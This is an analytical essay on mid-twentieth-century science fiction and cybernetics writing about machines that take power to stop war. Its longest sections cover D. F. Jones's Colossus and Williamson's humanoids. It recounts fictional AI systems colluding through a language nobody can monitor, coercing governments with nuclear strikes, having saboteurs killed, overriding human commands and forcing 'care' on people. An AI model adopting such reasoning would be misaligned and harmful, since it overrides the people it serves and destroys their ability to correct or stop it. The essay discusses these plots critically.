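# Machines that seize control to stop war in twentieth-century science fiction

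## What are these stories, and what were they responding to?

Machines that take power over people to stop them fighting are a recurring subject of twentieth-century science fiction. American and British writers produced most of the well-known examples between the 1940s and the early 1980s, in magazines, novels and films. The ruler may be a computer in command of nuclear missiles, a household robot or, in one famous case, a set of economic planning machines that hardly anyone suspects of being in charge. The machines rule for much the same reason in each story, which is that people left to themselves will go to war.

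In these stories, people build a machine for defence or service, and it turns out to have abilities they did not expect. It concludes that people themselves are the cause of war, then seizes power or extends the power it already has. A *peace-enforcing machine* is any fictional machine that takes or holds power over people to prevent war or violence. A *war computer* is a fictional computer built to plan, direct or deter war, whatever it does later. Colossus, the American missile computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), is both. The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) are only peace-enforcing machines, since their work is housework. The computer in the film *WarGames* (1983) is only a war computer, since it runs war simulations and has no wish to govern anybody.

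Not every story has all four parts. In some, people give the machine its power, so it doesn't have to seize it. In others, the machine does more or less what its designers intended but goes further than expected.

The older and more familiar plot is the robot revolt, in which machines turn on people out of hatred or to save themselves. Its model is Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the Czech play of 1920 that introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory sells artificial workers by the thousand as labourers and soldiers. Radius, a Robot with an unusually good brain, refuses to work for people who only give orders, and tells the manager's wife, "I want to be master over people." Soon afterwards the Robots seize the firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships. In a handbill, they call man a parasite and order all Robots to "kill all mankind" but save the factories.

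Peace plays no part in the Robots' revolt in Čapek's *R.U.R.* His Robots make war worse. Governments clamour for more of them to strengthen their armies, and Robot troops kill over seven hundred thousand civilians, evidently at their commander's order. Even after the revolt breaks out, the manager plans to keep humans safe by building separate national Robots who will hate one another. The Robots want to get rid of people, while a peace-enforcing machine wants them alive and usually comfortable, which makes its case much harder to dismiss.

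These are the main works from 1940 to 1983.

| Year | Work | Author | Machine | Route to power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | "Farewell to the Master" | Harry Bates | Gnut, a robot | Mastery that people mistake for service |
| 1947 | "With Folded Hands" | Jack Williamson | The humanoids | Care that nobody may refuse |
| 1950 | "The Evitable Conflict" | Isaac Asimov | The Machines | Quiet steering of the world economy |
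| 1951 | *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (film) | Edmund H. North (script), Robert Wise (director) | Gort and other robot police | A grant of power that nobody can revoke |
| 1953 | "The Defenders" | Philip K. Dick | The "leadies", robot soldiers | False news of a war |
| 1953 | "Watchbird" | Robert Sheckley | The watchbirds | A widening idea of what counts as murder |
| 1960 | *Vulcan's Hammer* | Philip K. Dick | Vulcan 3 | A grant of authority after a world war |
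| 1966 | *Colossus* (filmed 1970) | D. F. Jones | Colossus | Missiles under its own command |
| 1983 | *WarGames* (film) | Lawrence Lasker and Walter F. Parkes (script), John Badham (director) | WOPR | Launch control in place of human officers |

Jones was British and the other writers worked in the United States. The core stories therefore come from two countries that had the atomic bomb or were about to have it, and they largely reflect those countries' worries. There are related stories from elsewhere, such as *Golem XIV*, in which the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined an American military computer that loses interest in war and takes up philosophy.

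### The bomb, and who should control it

On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with a single atomic bomb, and three days later a second bomb struck Nagasaki. A dispute between governments could now lead to the destruction of a city in a single morning. Few scientists expected the American monopoly to last, and the Soviet Union ended it by testing its own bomb in August 1949.

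One response was a proposal to put the bomb under an authority above nations. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international body that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and inspect the rest. The body would punish violators, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up the veto. The commission endorsed the plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

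Much of the quarrel was about who would do the enforcing. A body strong enough to punish a great power has to be beyond that power's control, and neither government trusted the people who might run it. A machine was an understandable choice for a storyteller because it belongs to no nation and cannot be bribed.

A larger campaign wanted a world government. Emery Reves argued in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) that wars happen because sovereign states have no law above them, and that only a common law could end war. Albert Einstein recommended the book. American campaigners founded the United World Federalists in 1947, and in 1949 more than a hundred members of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make world federation an aim of American policy. The Korean War, which began the next year, greatly weakened the movement. But for a few years it was respectable in ordinary politics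 to argue that the world had to choose between a single government and ruin, and a reader in 1950 would not have found a machine that offered the same choice especially strange.

Governments settled on *deterrence*, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker would not accept. For this to work, enough weapons have to survive a first strike, and the enemy has to believe that someone will use them. The second condition is a reason for automation. A frightened president might hesitate, so the threat is easier to believe if a machine is programmed to retaliate. But removing that hesitation also removes the last chance to stop a mistake, and real warning systems have produced false alarms.

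The nearest thing to a real war computer was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network that the United States built to defend itself against Soviet bombers. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the system, IBM built the computers, and the first centre began work in 1958. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to large computers, which combined them into one picture of the sky. Operators picked out aircraft on a screen with a light gun. The computer worked out a course for interception and could send steering instructions straight to a fighter's autopilot. The system was only "semi-automatic" because people still decided which aircraft were hostile and whether to shoot, but a novelist could imagine a machine that made those decisions itself.

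The dates limit how much any of this can explain. SAGE came too late to influence Williamson, Asimov or Sheckley, though not Jones. Bates published his story in 1940, before the atomic bomb existed. The 1951 film adaptation, *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, added a warning about atomic weapons and a police force of robots to prevent aggression. The idea of a machine that rules people therefore predates the bomb, though the bomb seems to have supplied the reason for its rule.

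### Dubarle's governing machine

The most precise early description of such a ruler appeared in a review of *Cybernetics*, the book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener that gave its name to a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. The book came out in October 1948, and the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* printed the review on 28 December. The reviewer, Père Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic. *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) counts the review among the first articles on the new calculators in the general press. Almost no machine in the world could then be called a computer, and certainly none in France.

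Dubarle thought the new machines probably mattered more than the atomic bomb. The full French text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), starts from modest examples: a device that lets blind people read print by sound, an automatic bibliography, a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, a machine to run a postal cheque office, and a chess player. All of them gather information and turn it into knowledge or a decision. Dubarle asked why there couldn't also be a machine that collects figures on production and markets, allows for average human psychology, and works out what will probably happen next. He then asked why a larger one couldn't cover all political decisions, for many states or for a single government of the planet. He called it a *machine à gouverner* (governing machine) and said it might make up for the obvious inadequacy of the usual politicians, for good or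 for ill.

Dubarle's argument rests on game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of players who each choose the best strategy against the others. He treated human affairs as a game with many players and incomplete rules. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every part of the game, and the only one able to coordinate all the partial decisions. The state could then give anyone else the choice of "either immediate ruin, or planned co-operation", in Wiener's translation. It could do this without outside violence because it would be playing better than everyone else.

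Dubarle then gave reasons to doubt that the machine would work. It would have to handle a large volume of data and, worse, the rules of the human game change while people play it, partly because the players react to each result. He pointed to the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American election. As far as he could judge, only two conditions could make the game stable enough to manage. Either the mass of players stays ignorant and a skilled player exploits this, perhaps with some method of paralysing their awareness, or the players have enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged leaders.

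Those two conditions closely match two of the main routes to machine rule in the fiction. The first is *concealed control*, in which a machine steers people without their knowledge, as in "The Evitable Conflict", which Asimov published eighteen months later. The second is *voluntary handover*, in which people decide to give a machine lasting power over them. The novelists need not have read *Le Monde*, since anyone who asks how a calculating machine could govern people who keep changing their minds will probably reach similar answers.

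Dubarle disliked where it led. He saw the people of his century hesitating between endless turbulence and an enormous Leviathan, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century name for an all-powerful state that people submit to for safety. He thought deliberate injustice might be the only basis for the "statistical happiness" of the masses in a world state, and that such a world would be hell for anyone who saw it clearly.

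Triclot argues that the machine Dubarle imagined reflected French ideas of what a computer was. Louis Couffignal, who led the main French project, modelled his machine on an office of human clerks and treated its design as a problem in organising work, so it was natural to imagine a giant machine for administration. Dubarle soon came to see the prospect as less immediate, writing in *Esprit* in September 1950 that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

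### Wiener's answer

Wiener had his own reasons to take the matter seriously. He had worked on anti-aircraft prediction during the war, and afterward he refused to supply information about guided missiles. In his letter of refusal, which the quotation collection *Norbert Wiener* dates to December 1946, he wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information was not necessarily innocent. He added that the atomic scientists had ended up putting unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it.

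Wiener answered Dubarle in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book published in 1950 and revised in 1954. He discussed chess before turning to the governing machine. Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories had proposed a chess-playing machine and suggested that it might be a first step towards one that could evaluate military situations and choose the best move. Wiener considered that prospect imminent and dangerous. He then quoted Dubarle at length, and in the revised text he disagreed with him about what there was to fear.

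Wiener feared that a person or a group would use such machines to "increase their control over the rest of the human race". He did not fear that the machine would take control by itself, since it was "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. Leaders might also govern without the machine, using techniques as narrow and indifferent as if a machine had devised them. Wiener thought this was already happening. Government agencies were applying game theory to war, and he saw signs that the Russians had refined it by allowing for the fatigue of the players. A sort of governing machine was thus at work on both sides of the Cold War, with people as its parts. He wrote that armies, laboratories and corporations could be machines of flesh and blood, and that this made little difference to the result.

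Wiener's view rejects the last part of the plot, in which the machine seizes power, but not the whole plot. He said that the machine could not *yet* take in the range of human possibility, and that this weakness had saved people "so far". He also distinguished two kinds of decision-making machine. One cannot learn and carries out its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through the death of his son. The other learns, and need not decide as its makers would have. He even allowed that a learning chess machine whose builders had not fixed the rules of chess as constraints might change without notice into a machine doing a different task. That comes close to the second part of the plot, in which the machine develops abilities nobody planned for. But he held that whoever handed a decision to either kind of machine remained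 responsible for it.

Wiener was still worried when he wrote the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, where he said that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon". Commentators still emphasize this side of his work. In *Has the cyber-world become a reality?*, Triclot lists among Wiener's principles that machines that govern are an illusion, and Nemenyi (2023) regards his cybernetics as the richest philosophical discussion of robots and power since Čapek.

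Much of the period's fiction was closer to Wiener's view than to Dubarle's nightmare. Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, surveyed computer stories for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation* and found that domination by machines no longer seemed a major theme. More of the stories treated people as responsible for what computers did. In "Sam Hall", a totalitarian government uses a computer to hold power, and the chief programmer starts a revolution by tampering with the records. In "The Pacifist", a designer gives his machine a circuit that makes it answer every military problem with an insult, so it obstructs war without ruling anyone. However, Ascher mostly excluded robots, so her sample left out Williamson's humanoids, and she was writing four years before *Colossus*.

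## How does Colossus turn a defence system into a world government?

*Colossus* was D. F. Jones's first novel and came out too late for Ascher's survey. According to Hachette, which sells the book, Jones (1917–1981) was a British writer who had been a naval commander in the Second World War. Joseph Sargent directed the film for Universal Pictures from a script by James Bridges, and it opened in New York in the spring of 1970.

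The novel and the film tell nearly the same story. Colossus, an American computer in charge of nuclear missiles, discovers a Soviet computer that does the same job, and the two join up and make both governments obey them. Colossus needs very few new powers to do this, because the Americans give it the missiles on the first day and it uses them to force further concessions.

### A machine that nobody can switch off

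In the novel's opening chapter, which BingeBooks reprints from a 2019 edition, Charles Forbin, the scientist who has led the project for twelve years, comes to the White House to tell the President of the United States of North America that Colossus is ready. The President mentions that Truman was in office when Forbin was "in diapers". Forbin is in his early fifties, so the year must be around 2000. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) puts the whole trilogy in the later twenty-second century, which can't be right for the first book.

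Colossus will detect an attack and retaliate without human approval, so no president can delay the response by hesitating. Jones's President also has a personal reason to like the arrangement: he doesn't want responsibility for the decision. He recalls the sign on Truman's desk about where the buck stops, and says that Colossus will take the "big buck of a mega-million lives" that every president has carried since Roosevelt. He also plans to declassify the entire project at once and hand out diagrams and photographs at a televised press conference. The disclosure serves a purpose, since Colossus can't frighten the Soviets unless they know about it.

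Forbin is uneasy and reminds the President of an insecticide that killed every insect that ate the red mite but left the mite thriving, until people had to abandon small towns and the Army went over the fields with flame-throwers. The President answers that the country beat the mites. Forbin agrees, but says that the country could withdraw the insecticide, and "this time there is no way of walking back". He adds that "unstoppability" is the whole point of the project.

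The makers of Colossus practise *irrevocable delegation*, giving a machine authority that they cannot later withdraw. If the Americans could switch their deterrent off, an enemy might find a way to switch it off too, or might scare the Americans into doing it, so the designers left themselves no access to it. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quotes a line from the novel that "no human being can touch Colossus" once it has started. The film puts the computer under the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. Scalar's *Colossus*, an online essay on the film, describes the long wordless opening in which Forbin personally switches the system on and irrevocably gives it the missiles.

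The first chapter reveals that Colossus carried out its own final inspection. A research group at Yale had concluded that the machine could check itself better than its makers could, and a second group in Boston agreed. Colossus examined its own workings for three days and nights, and declared itself satisfied an hour before the meeting. Forbin admits that this almost scares him, but the President thinks a better brain is just what they have been paying for.

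At this point, as far as anybody knows, Colossus has no aims of its own and threatens only a foreign attacker. The Americans are still free to leave it switched off, but in a single conversation the President dictates an order to activate it in about two days. Dellinger cites another early exchange in which a worried colleague says that scientists should be banned from reading *Frankenstein*, and Forbin replies that it should be required reading for everyone else.

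### "There is another system"

Almost the first thing Colossus does in the film is send the message "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM", along with the coordinates. The CIA director admits that his agency had seen signs of a large Soviet defence project but did not know what it was. Asked how the machine worked this out, Forbin says that Colossus may be built better than they thought. The Soviet government then announces that a computer called Guardian controls its missiles.

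Colossus asks for a direct line to Guardian, its Soviet counterpart. In the novel, the request alarms Forbin, because the machine he designed shouldn't have been able to ask for anything. But he decides that it fits the machine's mission, since a computer built to stop a Soviet attack would have good reason to find out what the Soviet computer is about to do. In the film, the President agrees because he hopes to learn what Guardian can do. Guardian asks its own makers for the same line, and they hope to learn much the same about Colossus.

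Colossus still makes no threat, and either government could refuse without any known penalty. Both agree, after taking precautions to protect their secrets. The machines begin with multiplication tables, which amuses the staff. Soon they are exchanging mathematics that nobody can follow. In the novel they go on to scientific theories beyond anything people have discovered, too fast for either side to monitor. In the film they also settle on a common language that no human can interpret. The precautions are now useless because neither government can tell what its machine is revealing.

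So the American President and the Soviet leader agree to cut the line to protect their military secrets from each other. It is a rare moment of co-operation between them, and the last important decision they make freely.

### The first missiles

Both machines demand their communication line back. When the two leaders refuse, Colossus fires a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union, and Guardian fires one at Texas.

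Colossus still wants only the link, but it has learned how to force people to give it what it wants. It doesn't have to fire at its own country, because it can withhold the protection the Americans built it to provide. Each machine also controls its country's defences against incoming missiles, and in the novel neither will shoot down the missile coming towards its own people until the line is open again. The leaders have a few minutes to decide whether to reopen the line or let a large number of people die, and they give in.

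In the novel, the machines then destroy both missiles in flight, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. In the film, Colossus stops the missile heading for an American air base, but the American missile hits an oil installation in Siberia and destroys a nearby town. TCM's *The Forbin Project*, the film's page in the Turner Classic Movies database, says that the two governments restored the line at the last minute, but too late to save the town. Young's notes on the film give the same outcome. The film is harder on the politicians, because their delay leads to the town's destruction.

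Both governments in the film then lie about it. The Americans announce that a missile went off course in a test and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite. This keeps the public calm, but it also means almost nobody outside the two governments knows there is anything to resist.

### Watching Forbin

Forbin arranges to meet Guardian's designer, called Kupri in the novel and Kuprin in the film, to look for a way to stop the machines. In the film they meet in Rome. Colossus finds out, and the two computers order Forbin home. They consider Kuprin redundant and tell the Soviet government to have him killed or lose Moscow, so Soviet agents shoot him. According to TCM, the two men had already made plans to destroy the computers, but Young says the agents shot Kuprin before Forbin could discuss what to do. In the novel, Guardian has Kupri executed and beheaded for "anti-machine activities"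 and orders the deaths of other scientists who worked on it.

The computers have no robots or soldiers, so people carry out all of these killings. A missile is poorly suited to killing one man in Rome, but a government that fears for its capital will send somebody with a gun. The Soviet leaders could protect Kuprin and risk Moscow, but few governments would take that risk for one scientist. From here on, Colossus rules mainly through the police, officials and armed forces of the states that built it.

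Colossus keeps Forbin alive because it needs him. Dellinger describes him as a prisoner in all but name who serves as the machine's spokesman. Cameras and microphones follow him day and night, and in the novel Colossus also listens to the hotline between Moscow and Washington. Forbin's one remaining idea is to claim that he needs private visits from a mistress, so that his colleague Cleo Markham can play the part and carry messages to the others. In the film the pretence becomes a real affair.

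TCM quotes the negotiation in which Colossus asks Forbin how many nights a week he requires sex. Forbin says every night. "Not want. Require," says Colossus, and they settle on four. The joke shows what kind of ruler Colossus intends to be. It is willing to meet people's needs, but it will decide what counts as a need. The scene also shows a limit to its power. Colossus doesn't understand sex and has to take Forbin's word for some of it, so he gets a few hours a week without a camera.

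### The secret disarmament

Forbin uses those hours to plan. Nobody can reach the computer inside its mountain, but technicians still have to service the missiles, and without working warheads Colossus couldn't threaten anyone. In both versions the two governments agree to disable the weapons secretly during routine maintenance. In the film the scheme is meant to take three years, and the technicians replace the detonators with fakes that Colossus shouldn't be able to detect.

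Colossus then appears to help them. It announces that it and Guardian are now a single machine, and orders both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it doesn't yet control. In the film, Forbin's group celebrates, because re-aiming the missiles gives the technicians an excuse to open them up much sooner. At this stage people can still pretend to obey Colossus while secretly disobeying it, and for a while this seems to work.

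Some of the film's programmers are less patient and try to overload the computer with a doctored version of an ordinary test program. The attempt fails, and Colossus has two of them shot outside their workplace, orders that the bodies lie there for a day before cremation, and names their replacements.

The disarmament fails too. In the novel, Colossus notices the sabotage and sets off the warhead that technicians are tampering with at an American missile silo. Forbin hears of the explosion while arguing with Colossus about its plans for humanity. Colossus then destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile. In the film, Colossus waits until it has the whole world's attention, then blows up two missiles where they stand, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, killing thousands. It explains that it had been watching the saboteurs and that people must learn not to interfere.

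The Soviet missile is the more effective detail. Two countries built these arsenals to destroy each other, and a single machine can now use either of them on anyone. It punishes American disobedience with a weapon that the American deterrent was supposed to keep away. After this, no one can make a choice in secret.

### The voice of world control

In the film, Colossus addresses the world on television. TCM quotes the speech as beginning, "This is the voice of world control. I bring you peace." Colossus offers peace with plenty and contentment to people who obey, and the peace of "unburied death" ("unburied dead" in some other quotations) to those who don't.

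In these stories, a *bargain* is the exchange a machine offers or imposes, usually peace and plenty in return for obedience. An *ultimatum* is a bargain backed by an open threat of destruction. Colossus's ultimatum is about as plain as one can be, although the visitor's speech at the end of *The Day the Earth Stood Still* is nearly as plain. Colossus promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease, and says it will extend itself into more machines devoted to "the wider fields of truth and knowledge".

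Colossus gives reasons as well as threats. It says that people are their own worst enemy and that it will restrain them. It had to kill thousands to establish control, it argues, but this will prevent millions of deaths later. It predicts that people will come to defend it out of self-interest, which it considers the most enduring human trait. It calls freedom an illusion and says people will lose only their pride, which will suffer less under a machine than under other humans.

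Colossus offers no argument for its claim that freedom is an illusion. Its claim about thousands and millions makes its listeners uncomfortable because it closely resembles their own governments' justification for nuclear weapons. Its point about pride also has some force. Before Colossus, one man in Washington and a few in Moscow could have ended most lives on Earth without asking anyone, so ordinary people had little freedom to lose on the question of nuclear war. But people can replace or outlive a president, and Colossus plans to be permanent.

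After the speech, Colossus orders the construction of an even more advanced computer. In the novel it picks the Isle of Wight, off the south coast of England, as the site and evicts everyone who lives there. In the film the site is Crete, and half a million people are evicted. In both versions the land belongs to a country that built neither machine and never agreed to anything. This is perhaps the clearest sign that Colossus has become a world government, because until then it had mostly given orders to the two states that armed it.

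In the last scene Colossus tells Forbin that in time he will come to respect and even love it. The film ends on Forbin's answer, "Never!" In the novel Forbin, in despair over the latest deaths, first asks Colossus to kill him. He also swears "Never!", but Jones ends the book by repeating the word with a question mark. Dellinger's summary stops at the exclamation mark, which makes the novel sound more defiant than it is. Jones seems to have thought that Colossus might be right about Forbin, and the sequels partly bear this out.

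### Does Colossus disobey?

Critics disagree about whether Colossus rebels against its purpose or carries it out. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, the computer "develops ambitions of its own, ignoring all commands". Science Fiction Filmsite's *Colossus*, a University of Michigan page, calls the film a perfect example of a machine that turns on its makers without any sabotage. Several details of the plot support the first view. Nobody planned for Colossus to make requests, it fires on a country that isn't attacking, and its interest in truth and knowledge has no obvious connection with missile defence.

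Others think that the machine works as intended. Cynthia C. Scott writes in the magazine *Strange Horizons* that Colossus aims to guard world peace and must control humanity to do so, because humanity is the greatest source of war. The podcast notes in The Next Reel's *Colossus* likewise say that Colossus is frightening because it doesn't malfunction. In the film, as quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*, the machine itself says, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained."

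Colossus's makers built it to ignore commands, so the charge that it does so is weaker than it looks. If it had stood down whenever a worried president told it to, it would have failed the specification that Forbin certifies in the first chapter. Its makers also designed it to be ready to kill, because it could not deter an attack unless it was willing to fire.

The makers never settled exactly what Colossus was for. In the announcement that Kirkus Reviews quotes, the President gives it responsibility for "the defense of the nation" and of the free world. Colossus says that its object is to prevent war. While the only danger is a Soviet attack, deterring that attack serves both aims. The two aims diverge when Guardian appears, because two computers that want to prevent war can do it by combining. From then on, the American government is one of the two parties that might start a war. A machine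 preventing war might destroy Los Angeles if it thought the lesson would last, which a machine defending the nation could not do.

The second reading therefore explains more of the story, though it has trouble with the first launch. The two leaders were getting on unusually well when they cut the line, and no war was in prospect. Colossus began a nuclear exchange to get the line restored, which fits an order to prevent war only if Colossus already considered the link essential to peace. The new computer and the research programme are also hard to derive from that order. Colossus seems to carry out one version of its purpose at the expense of the version the Americans cared about, and to pick up some interests of its own.

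The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction takes the film's message to be the usual one, that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender our autonomy to machines. That reading fits the film's last line much better than it fits the novel, which ends on a question mark.

### The sequels change sides

Jones wrote two more books about Colossus, which make the machine look considerably better, or at least more useful. *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) opens five years after the takeover, when many people love Colossus, much as it predicted. Dellinger describes a Sect that worships it and treats "Father Forbin" as its apostle. Colossus is still trying to understand human emotion and runs experiments to do so. In one, it tests whether an artist will give his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. Hachette's *The Fall of Colossus* adds that Colossus has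 banned art and watches everyone constantly, while a secret group, the Fellowship, risks death to bring it down.

Cleo, now Forbin's wife, and his old colleague Blake lead the resistance without telling him. They get help from Martians, who make contact by radio and say they are worried that Colossus may extend its rule to Mars. Forbin joins the plot after Colossus imprisons Cleo, and the conspirators wipe the computer's memory by following Martian instructions. They learn only afterwards that Colossus expected trouble from Mars and was preparing for it. A Martian invasion force is already on its way, and the Earth has no defence.

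In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians arrive as two enormous black spheres, which turn out to be the living moons of Mars. They want half of the Earth's oxygen to shield them from the radiation of an exploding star in the Crab Nebula. Forbin protests that this would kill a quarter of the human race, but the Martians are no more open to such arguments than Colossus was. Forbin keeps the world government going by bluff while he and Blake, who helped overthrow Colossus, work in secret to bring it back. Blake's group restores the machine as a deterrent, with enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world if the Martians won't back down.

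Colossus then surprises them by letting the Martians take the oxygen. It has calculated that the Sun will one day expand and swallow the Earth but not Mars, and that humanity will need Mars as a refuge. Forbin destroys the oxygen collector with an old warship but dies in the attack. Colossus and the Martians only then work out a slower method that leaves life on Earth undisturbed. Forbin becomes a legend, and Colossus remains humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves.

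The sequels reverse much of the first book. By 1977 the danger comes from losing the machine, and the people who fought it for their freedom turn out to have been helping an invader. This is a weaker argument for obeying Colossus than it might appear, because Jones had to bring in living moons to make the machine necessary, and no resistance could reasonably have planned for those. Colossus would also have let a quarter of humanity die for the sake of people in the very distant future, just as it killed thousands in the first book for the sake of millions, and the better solution came after Forbin disobeyed it.

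### How the film did

Reviewers liked both the novel and the film. Kirkus Reviews called the book's impact "stunning" and praised Jones's precision and assurance. Alastair Bevan, in the British magazine *SF Impulse*, called the theme familiar but found the book compulsively readable. Hachette, which as the publisher naturally selects favourable reviews, still prints praise from the *New York Times* and *Publishers Weekly*.

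The film cost about $2 million. The producer, Stanley Chase, wanted a relative unknown to play Forbin and chose Hans Gudegast, who had to change his name to Eric Braeden because the head of the studio would not give a German name top billing in an American film. According to The Next Reel, the Control Data Corporation supplied real computer equipment worth $4.8 million, more than twice the film's budget, but according to TCM, the computer on screen was the studio's payroll machine. Control Data's name is prominent on the equipment, which supports the first account, though both may be partly true.

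According to Scalar's essay, the film appeared just a few months after engineers first connected two computers on the ARPANET, the American research network that later grew into the internet. That made a story about two computers that become dangerous when somebody connects them topical. Universal apparently noticed this, since *Variety* reported that the studio meant to sell the film as "science-fact".

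The film was clearly a commercial failure. Universal tested it at a single New York cinema in May 1970, with no publicity, and it took $7,473 in its first week. The studio had changed the title from *Colossus* to *The Forbin Project* because it feared people would expect another muscleman epic like the *Hercules* films. It withdrew the film, then brought it back in Los Angeles in August under both titles together. In October, 37 screens in and around New York took a disappointing $150,000. By then, the cinemas that *Variety* tracked had taken $308,828 in total. The real figure must have been higher, since *Variety* didn't track every cinema.

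The film got fairly good reviews. Vincent Canby of the *New York Times* thought it was not as good as *Dr. Strangelove* but enjoyed its humour and intelligence, and recommended it to anyone who wanted to see a film and had nothing special in mind. Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* rated it above average but found the ending, in which the machine wins, ineffective. In 1971 it was nominated for a Hugo Award, the main prize that science fiction fans give. In 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the decade, behind *The Exorcist*.

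## What goes wrong when machines are told only to protect people?

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." take over a series of planets using free trials and a legal form, whereas Colossus needed nuclear missiles to take over one. *Astounding Science Fiction*, then the leading American magazine in the field, printed the story in July 1947, less than two years after Hiroshima. The robots, called humanoids, have no military purpose. Each one wears its instructions on a yellow name plate: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

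This is *guardianship*, rule over people without asking their consent, justified as care for them. The trouble comes from the humanoids' instructions, which they always follow and never lie about.

### Two days in Two Rivers

Underhill sells androids, big clumsy household robots, in a small town called Two Rivers. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a gleaming new building on what was a vacant lot the week before. A small black humanoid greets him by name and offers him a free demonstration at home. It gives him a booklet of before-and-after pictures, in which a woman toils at a stove, a typewriter and an industrial machine, and then enjoys herself while a humanoid does the work. As he flees, it calls after him that it is time to discuss liquidating his business.

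By the next evening he has almost no business left to liquidate. One of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid says he doesn't have to work any more. A customer who has seen a humanoid returns her android, although it does everything the guarantee promised. The bank, which has just received a large deposit from the Humanoid Institute, refuses him another loan and threatens him with bankruptcy. His last shipment of androids arrives on a truck whose owners have already signed their company over to the humanoids.

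Most of the pressure on Underhill comes from people making sensible choices. The customer and the banker are both right, one that the humanoid is better and the other that the agency is finished. But Underhill himself isn't allowed to choose. A humanoid waiting in his office asks him to assign his property to the Institute in exchange for its service. When he replies that he would rather run his own business, support his own family and take care of himself, it tells him that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, its name for the rule on the name plate.

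Of the duties in the rule, the humanoids give obedience the least weight. When Underhill orders the humanoid to get out, it stands still until he calms down, then puts the form on his desk, explains about the bank deposit and leaves. The name plate doesn't specify which duty comes first when a person orders a humanoid to stop protecting him, but the humanoids clearly put protection first.

### From danger to unhappiness

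On the way home, Underhill drives through a stop light. A humanoid temporarily helping the police pulls him over and says that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The police will go too, once "every human being is completely supervised".

This first extends the rule from harm to risk. Protecting people means preventing accidents, so the humanoids have to forbid anything that might cause one and watch everybody all the time to know what people are about to do.

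The humanoids also put an end to human work, for a related reason. Some jobs are dangerous, and the humanoids do every job better than people, so they see no need for people to go on looking after themselves. In Two Rivers, the shops and offices close before the cars disappear. The capital has already stopped doing business by the second day.

Finally, the humanoids extend the rule to unhappiness. The name plate doesn't mention happiness, but they talk about it from the start, and the first one Underhill meets says they have eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets. If misery is a kind of harm, they have to guard people against that too. People with nothing to do and no privacy are likely to be miserable, but the humanoids can't give them back their work or their cars without breaking the rule, so they change the people instead. They forbid suicide, and if people resist, they operate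 on their brains to make them content. In 1947 surgeons were performing lobotomies on psychiatric patients as a serious treatment, so Williamson's readers would have recognized this as medicine.

A humanoid tells Underhill that it cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another". Colossus excuses its killings in much the same way. But the humanoids' exception doesn't cover brain surgery on a man who is merely unhappy, since he threatens nobody else. They presumably don't count the operation as an injury.

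The NBC radio series *Dimension X* broadcast an adaptation of the story in 1950. Tangent Online's *Dimension X — "With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* blames the problem on robots taking their slogan "much too seriously". This is a little misleading, because their maker wanted them to take it completely seriously.

### The man who made them

Their maker is a ragged old man named Sledge, whom Underhill's wife, Aurora, has taken in as a lodger in the couple's garage apartment. Sledge says he is a scientist from the planet Wing IV, 109 light-years away. Underhill privately gives lodgers a point for every impossible thing they tell him, and Sledge gets an excellent score, but his claims are true.

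Sledge discovered rhodomagnetism, a fictional force like magnetism but associated with rhodium, ruthenium and palladium instead of iron, nickel and cobalt. It travels instantly over any distance and can split most heavy atoms. The discovery led to a war that killed most of the people on Wing IV. In his grief, Sledge used the same science to build the humanoids, machines meant to prevent another war. A single brain on Wing IV powers and controls them all, and the units that people meet are only its senses and limbs.

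Sledge had watched people turn one of his discoveries into a weapon, so he made sure nobody could misuse the next one. This is irrevocable delegation, as with Colossus, but Sledge distrusted everybody, not just an enemy. When he understood what his humanoids were doing to people, he found that his safeguards prevented him from changing them too. He has been running from them for nearly fifty years.

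Sledge's last plan is to destroy the central brain on Wing IV with a rhodomagnetic beam. Underhill helps him, but the plan fails. The humanoids don't punish Sledge, because they don't consider punishment part of their job. They take him away for surgery, and he comes back with no memory of his earlier life and says he is happy. A humanoid drives Underhill home, where he has nothing left to do but sit with folded hands.

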